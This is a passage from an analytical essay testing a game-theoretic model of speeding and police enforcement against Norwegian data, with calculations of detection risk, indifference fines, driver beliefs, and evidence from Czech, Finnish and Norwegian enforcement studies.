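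His figures for drink-driving show how misleading the ratio can be. The last column follows from the others and the total amount of traffic:

| Year | Share of driving over the alcohol limit | Detections per million km of drink-driving | Detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.37% | 44.7 | about 6,700 |
| 2019 | 0.17% | 56.2 | about 4,500 |
| 2022 | 0.30% | 37.5 | about 5,400 |

The risk of being caught was highest in the year when the police caught the fewest drunk drivers. It was high only because the estimated amount of drink-driving was so low that year, so the pairing of high risk with little drink-driving may not show deterrence. The estimate is also imprecise, because it rests on about 37 drivers who tested positive among 21,737. Six more or fewer, which could easily happen by chance, would change the share by about a sixth.

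The 96 data points are also not all independent. Elvik had a breakdown of speeding by severity only for 2019 and assumed that it was the same in every other year. Within each group of speed limits, slight and serious speeding therefore rise and fall almost exactly together in the data. In the worst case, only 32 of the data points are independent, and the estimate is no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The 2015 study suggested that enforcement deters serious speeding more than slight speeding, while the new one found hardly any difference. But because the breakdown was fixed, the violation figures couldn't have shown a larger fall in serious speeding.

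A better measure of enforcement would be one that doesn't depend on how people drive, such as the hours patrols spend on the road.

### The police don't seem to follow violations

In the 2024 report, Elvik also tests how the police respond, using the number of fixed fines for speeding as a measure of checks. Contrary to the game's predictions, checks tended to increase after violations fell and when fines were raised. The report gives only the signs of these estimates, not their size or margin of error, so it's hard to say how strongly they count against the game.

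The estimated response of enforcement to violations could have the wrong sign even if the police behaved exactly as in the game. If both rates follow a small closed orbit, enforcement peaks a quarter of a cycle after violations do, so it is at its average level both when violations are highest and when they are lowest. The correlation between the two rates on the same date is therefore close to zero, even though each side is constantly responding to the other. In the replicator equations, it is exactly zero over a full cycle, however large the orbit.

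Comparing one year's enforcement with the previous year's violations, as Elvik does, helps only if the cycle is long enough. For a regular small cycle lasting *T* years, the correlation is sin(2π/*T*), and it is the same for yearly changes as for levels:

| Length of cycle | Correlation between enforcement and violations a year earlier |
|---|---|
| 18 months | −0.87 |
| 2 years | 0 |
| 4 years | 1 |
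| 8 years | 0.71 |

If a cycle takes between one and two years, the police appear in yearly data to check less after violations rise, because by the following year violations have already fallen and enforcement is falling too. Monthly data would avoid this. Yearly averages can also hide a short cycle almost completely. In the running example, where a cycle takes 46 weeks, a yearly average retains only about 11 per cent of the swing.

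In the replicator equations, the level of enforcement determines how fast violations change, but Elvik compares changes in enforcement with changes in violations. On a small closed orbit, changes in the two rates over the same period are as uncorrelated as the rates themselves. A closer test of the game would be to check whether speeding falls in periods when enforcement is high and rises when it is low.

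For the same reason, the violation rate in a single year reveals little about the equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium that the Finnish study took from Bjørnskau and Elvik, drivers speed half the time. On Norwegian roads with limits of 50 km/h or more, about 56 per cent of traffic was over the limit in 2006 and 37 per cent in 2022. Either figure could be a point on a cycle around 50 per cent, or the equilibrium itself could have moved, for example because cameras had made checks cheaper. A fair comparison would require an average over at least one full cycle during which payoffs were stable.

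None of this explains why the police checked more when fines went up. Perhaps a government worried about road safety raises fines and orders more checks at the same time.

Data on seat belts fit the game's account of police behaviour better. Between 2006 and 2022, the share of people in light vehicles who didn't wear a seat belt fell from 8.6 to 2.2 per cent, and the number of fines for it fell from 54,094 to 2,763. Fines fell much faster than violations, as one would expect if the police stopped looking for a violation they rarely found. Violations didn't return, probably because more than 90 per cent of car traffic now has seat belt reminders. With a loud enough reminder, a driver has nothing to gain from leaving the belt off, so the condition that *g* is positive no longer holds.

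### Do checks follow road deaths?

Elvik suggests that the police may respond to deaths instead of violations. He compares four-year averages of road deaths since the 1970s with four-year averages of penalties per million vehicle kilometres. Enforcement tended to rise after periods of rising deaths and fall after periods of falling deaths.

This would make sense for a police force that answers to politicians and newspapers, because deaths get more attention than a small change in the share of drivers who exceed the limit. A version of the cycle would continue, since more speeding causes more deaths, but the police would react later and to a much noisier signal. The earlier result on delays suggests that this could make the swings larger.

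However, the evidence for the lag is only a visual comparison, and Elvik doesn't report a statistical test of it. Averaging over four years turns random ups and downs into smooth waves, and it's easy to find stretches where one wavy line seems to follow another.

Recent figures fit the idea. Road deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to MojaNorwegia's *It hasn't been this bad in years. Tragic accident statistics for 2025* (2026). Statistics from Politiet, the Norwegian police, show that penalties for speeding had been falling for three years and then rose by 10 per cent:

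| First half of | Penalties for speeding |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 60,023 |
| 2023 | 58,166 |
| 2024 | 54,740 |
| 2025 | 51,679 |
| 2026 | 56,619 |

But the same numbers could mean that deaths rose because enforcement had fallen, or that more people were speeding in 2026 and the same patrols caught more of them. Penalties also rose in only six of the twelve police districts, including by 72 per cent in Oslo. They fell in five and hardly changed in the other.

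### The fine that would make a driver indifferent

We can also test the game by putting real numbers into the driver's indifference condition. At 80 km/h a kilometre takes 45 seconds, and at 90 km/h it takes 40, so a driver who goes 10 km/h over an 80 km/h limit saves 5 seconds per kilometre. At a risk of 10.6 per million kilometres, the driver covers about 94,300 kilometres per detection and saves 131 hours. If an hour is worth *W* kroner to the driver, the fine that makes speeding and complying equally good is

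$$F=\frac{5W/3600}{10.6/1{,}000{,}000}\approx 131\,W$$

The fine for this offence is 3,350 kroner in Samferdselsdepartementet's *Forslag til endring i forskrift om forenklet forelegg i vegtrafikksaker*, the transport ministry's proposal to adjust fines for inflation in 2026. A driver would be indifferent at this fine only if an hour were worth about 26 kroner. For more realistic values of time, the fine would have to be much higher:

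| Value of an hour | Fine needed at the actual risk | Fine needed if drivers think the risk is 2.3 times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kroner | 13,100 | 5,700 |
| 200 kroner | 26,200 | 11,400 |
| 300 kroner | 39,300 | 17,100 |

The last column adjusts for how much drivers overestimate the risk, using a factor from Elvik's survey. Even then, a driver who values an hour at 200 kroner would need a fine more than three times the actual one.

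The calculation leaves out some reasons not to speed. If driving faster uses an extra 0.10 kroner of fuel per kilometre, the fine needed at 200 kroner an hour falls to about 16,800 kroner at the actual risk and 7,300 at the perceived one. The driver may also worry about crashing. In addition, the average risk of 10.6 isn't exactly the risk at 10 km/h over the limit, and if the true figure were 20, the fine needed would be about half as large. These corrections narrow the gap but don't obviously close it.

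If all drivers gained the same from speeding and cared only about time and fines, this gap would put Norway in the earlier case, where police can't check enough drivers and everybody speeds. But more than 60 per cent of traffic keeps to the limit, so most drivers must have other reasons to comply. Some are stuck behind slower cars or aren't in a hurry, and others are afraid of an accident or don't like breaking the law.

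At the actual risk, the expected fine is about 3.6 øre per kilometre (there are 100 øre in a krone), so fines then deter only drivers whose net gain from speeding, after all these other considerations, is between zero and 3.6 øre. If net gains are spread evenly between −55 and 38 øre per kilometre, 37 per cent of drivers speed, and a 10 per cent increase in the risk reduces speeding by about 1 per cent, as in Elvik's estimate. Abolishing fines would then raise the share of speeders only to 41 per cent.

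The size of the gap also suggests that Norwegian police cannot check as much as they would like, or as much as would be worthwhile. In *Assessing the efficiency of priorities for traffic law enforcement in Norway*, Elvik, Sogge and colleagues define enforcement as optimal when the last check prevents accidents worth as much as the check costs. By this standard there are far too few checks. Elvik estimates in a 2024 report that 3.2 times as much police enforcement would cost 898 million kroner a year, bring benefits of 1,653 million, and prevent 113 of the roughly 634 annual deaths and serious injuries.

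Police who are already at the limit of their budget have no reason to cut back when speeding falls slightly, which would explain why Elvik couldn't find the response that the game predicts. If police don't cut back, higher fines should reduce speeding at least a little. Using a model of accidents between 1980 and 2021, Elvik estimates that raising fines by 50 per cent would prevent just under three deaths and serious injuries a year.

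Norway's motorists' association, NAF, would also prefer more checks. When fines rose in March 2025, its press officer said it was high time somebody documented that high fines improve road safety (Digi.no, *Høyere bot for mobil i bil*, 2025).

### What drivers believe about the risk

To find out what drivers expect, Elvik's surveys ask about someone who drives 15 km/h over an 80 km/h limit every day for a year, on a road without a speed camera. Respondents choose between answers such as "certainly caught at least once", "about once every three years" and "never". Elvik converts the answers into an average number of detections a year and compares it with the actual number for a driver who covers a typical distance:

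| Survey | Detections a year, as drivers believe | Actual detections a year | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.40 | about 0.08 | about 5 times |
| 2014 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.09 | 3.7 to 4.5 times |
| 2024 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 2.2 to 2.4 times |

Drivers still overestimate the risk, but by less than before, because the actual risk nearly doubled between the last two surveys while the average belief hardly moved. The 2024 survey used a web panel instead of telephone interviews and offered an extra answer, so small changes in beliefs mean little. If drivers don't notice when their risk nearly doubles over ten years, they can hardly react to the small changes in enforcement that the cycle depends on.

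People who drive the most have the most realistic beliefs about the risk of getting caught, presumably because they have more chances to learn. In 2024, nearly half of drivers thought that someone more than 20 km/h over the limit was no more likely to get caught than someone less than 20 km/h over, when the risk is much higher.

The survey question describes one offence exactly, so it allows a closer calibration. At 95 km/h instead of 80, a driver saves 7.1 seconds per kilometre, and the proposed fine is 5,350 kroner. For a driver with the average belief about the risk and a typical yearly distance, speeding is worthwhile if an hour is worth more than about 96 kroner. At the actual risk from patrols, the threshold is about 40 kroner. Overestimating the risk therefore deters some drivers, and Elvik recommends keeping checks visible so that drivers don't discover how low the actual risk is.

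Other drivers use technology that tells them exactly where the police are. It is still legal in Norway, though Trygg Trafikk, a road safety organisation, calls for a ban in its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). A driver with a reliable warning knows the police's move before choosing their own, and can speed whenever there is no check ahead.

Suppose 30 per cent of drivers in the running example have such warnings. They speed on the 80 per cent of trips without a check and never get caught. The police still need to catch a violator in a quarter of their checks to break even, so in equilibrium the other drivers speed on about 36 per cent of trips. The overall violation rate is then 49 per cent, almost twice the original 25. A researcher using roadside counters would reject the prediction of 25 per cent, even though exactly a quarter of the drivers checked by the police would be speeding.

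### Tickets, fines and patrols

Some studies avoid the two-way influence between drivers and police by looking at situations where enforcement doesn't react to how people drive. These studies can't test the whole game, but they show more clearly how drivers respond to enforcement.

Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used data from automatic speed cameras in Říčany, a suburb of Prague. The cameras recorded every trip through the monitored zones, whether or not the car was speeding, so Dušek and Traxler could follow more than a million cars over several years. A car got a ticket if it was 14 km/h or more over the limit, and the fine rose from about $40 to $85 at a second, higher threshold. Drivers just above and just below a threshold should be similar, so any later difference in their driving is probably due to the ticket or the larger fine.

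After a ticket, the share of trips over the speed limit fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the chance of another ticket fell by 70 per cent. The change was immediate and lasted at least two years. The larger fine had no clear additional effect on average, although it slowed drivers further in conditions that favour speeding.

In Becker's model, a ticket shouldn't change a fully informed driver's behaviour, because the risk and the fine for the next offence stay the same. Dušek and Traxler conclude that drivers learn from a ticket that the limit is enforced, but get only a rough idea of how. Drivers could have settled just below the 14 km/h threshold, but they mostly slowed to just below the limit itself. The cameras also stayed in place, so drivers had no reason to return to their old beliefs.

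The result shows that drivers learn little more from paying a larger fine than a smaller one, but it doesn't show whether raising fines for everybody would reduce speeding. All drivers in Říčany faced the same scale of fines, and those above the second threshold had only paid more the last time they were fined. A well-publicised increase for all drivers might have a different effect.

Finnish fines offer a related test because they depend on income once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the limit, so the fine jumps steeply at that point for people with high incomes. The economist Martti Kaila found that drivers didn't gather just below the threshold, as they should if they knew the fines and could control their speed precisely. Drivers who had received a larger fine offended less often afterwards, but the effect faded within a year. In both countries, drivers responded more clearly to tickets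 they had received than to differences in the fines they might have to pay.

In a Norwegian experiment in the autumn of 1991, a special unit of five two-officer patrols worked on a 40-kilometre stretch of road for six weeks. *Increased police surveillance* (Vaa and Christensen, 1992) found a clear increase in drivers' perceived risk of being caught. So beliefs can change when the increase in enforcement is large and visible, even though they barely reacted to the slow increase in the national risk.

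A later experiment by Vaa, Christensen and Ragnøy (1995) varied the amount of enforcement. The police checked speeds on four stretches of road for an average of 5.4, 4.8, 3 and 1.4 hours a day, again for six weeks. The researchers measured speeds before, during and after the six weeks, on these stretches and on comparable roads without extra checks. Average speed and the number of speeding drivers clearly fell on the stretches checked for 5.4 and 3 hours a day. The effect lasted for up to ten weeks after the extra patrols ended.

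This experiment is better evidence that drivers respond to patrols than the national statistics are. The police set the extra patrol hours in advance, so the hours couldn't be a reaction to speeding during the experiment, and the analysis didn't require dividing by an uncertain number of violations. But four roads are too few to show how the effect depends on the number of hours, particularly since the clear results came from the roads with the most and the second-fewest hours.

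The experiment also bears out part of Bjørnskau and Elvik's first prediction, that drivers go back to speeding once the extra patrols have gone. It doesn't test the other part, that the police would withdraw the patrols *because* drivers had slowed down, since these patrols ended when the six weeks were over. To test that, researchers would have to let local commanders decide each week how many patrols to send, give some of them figures showing that speeding had fallen, and see whether they sent fewer.
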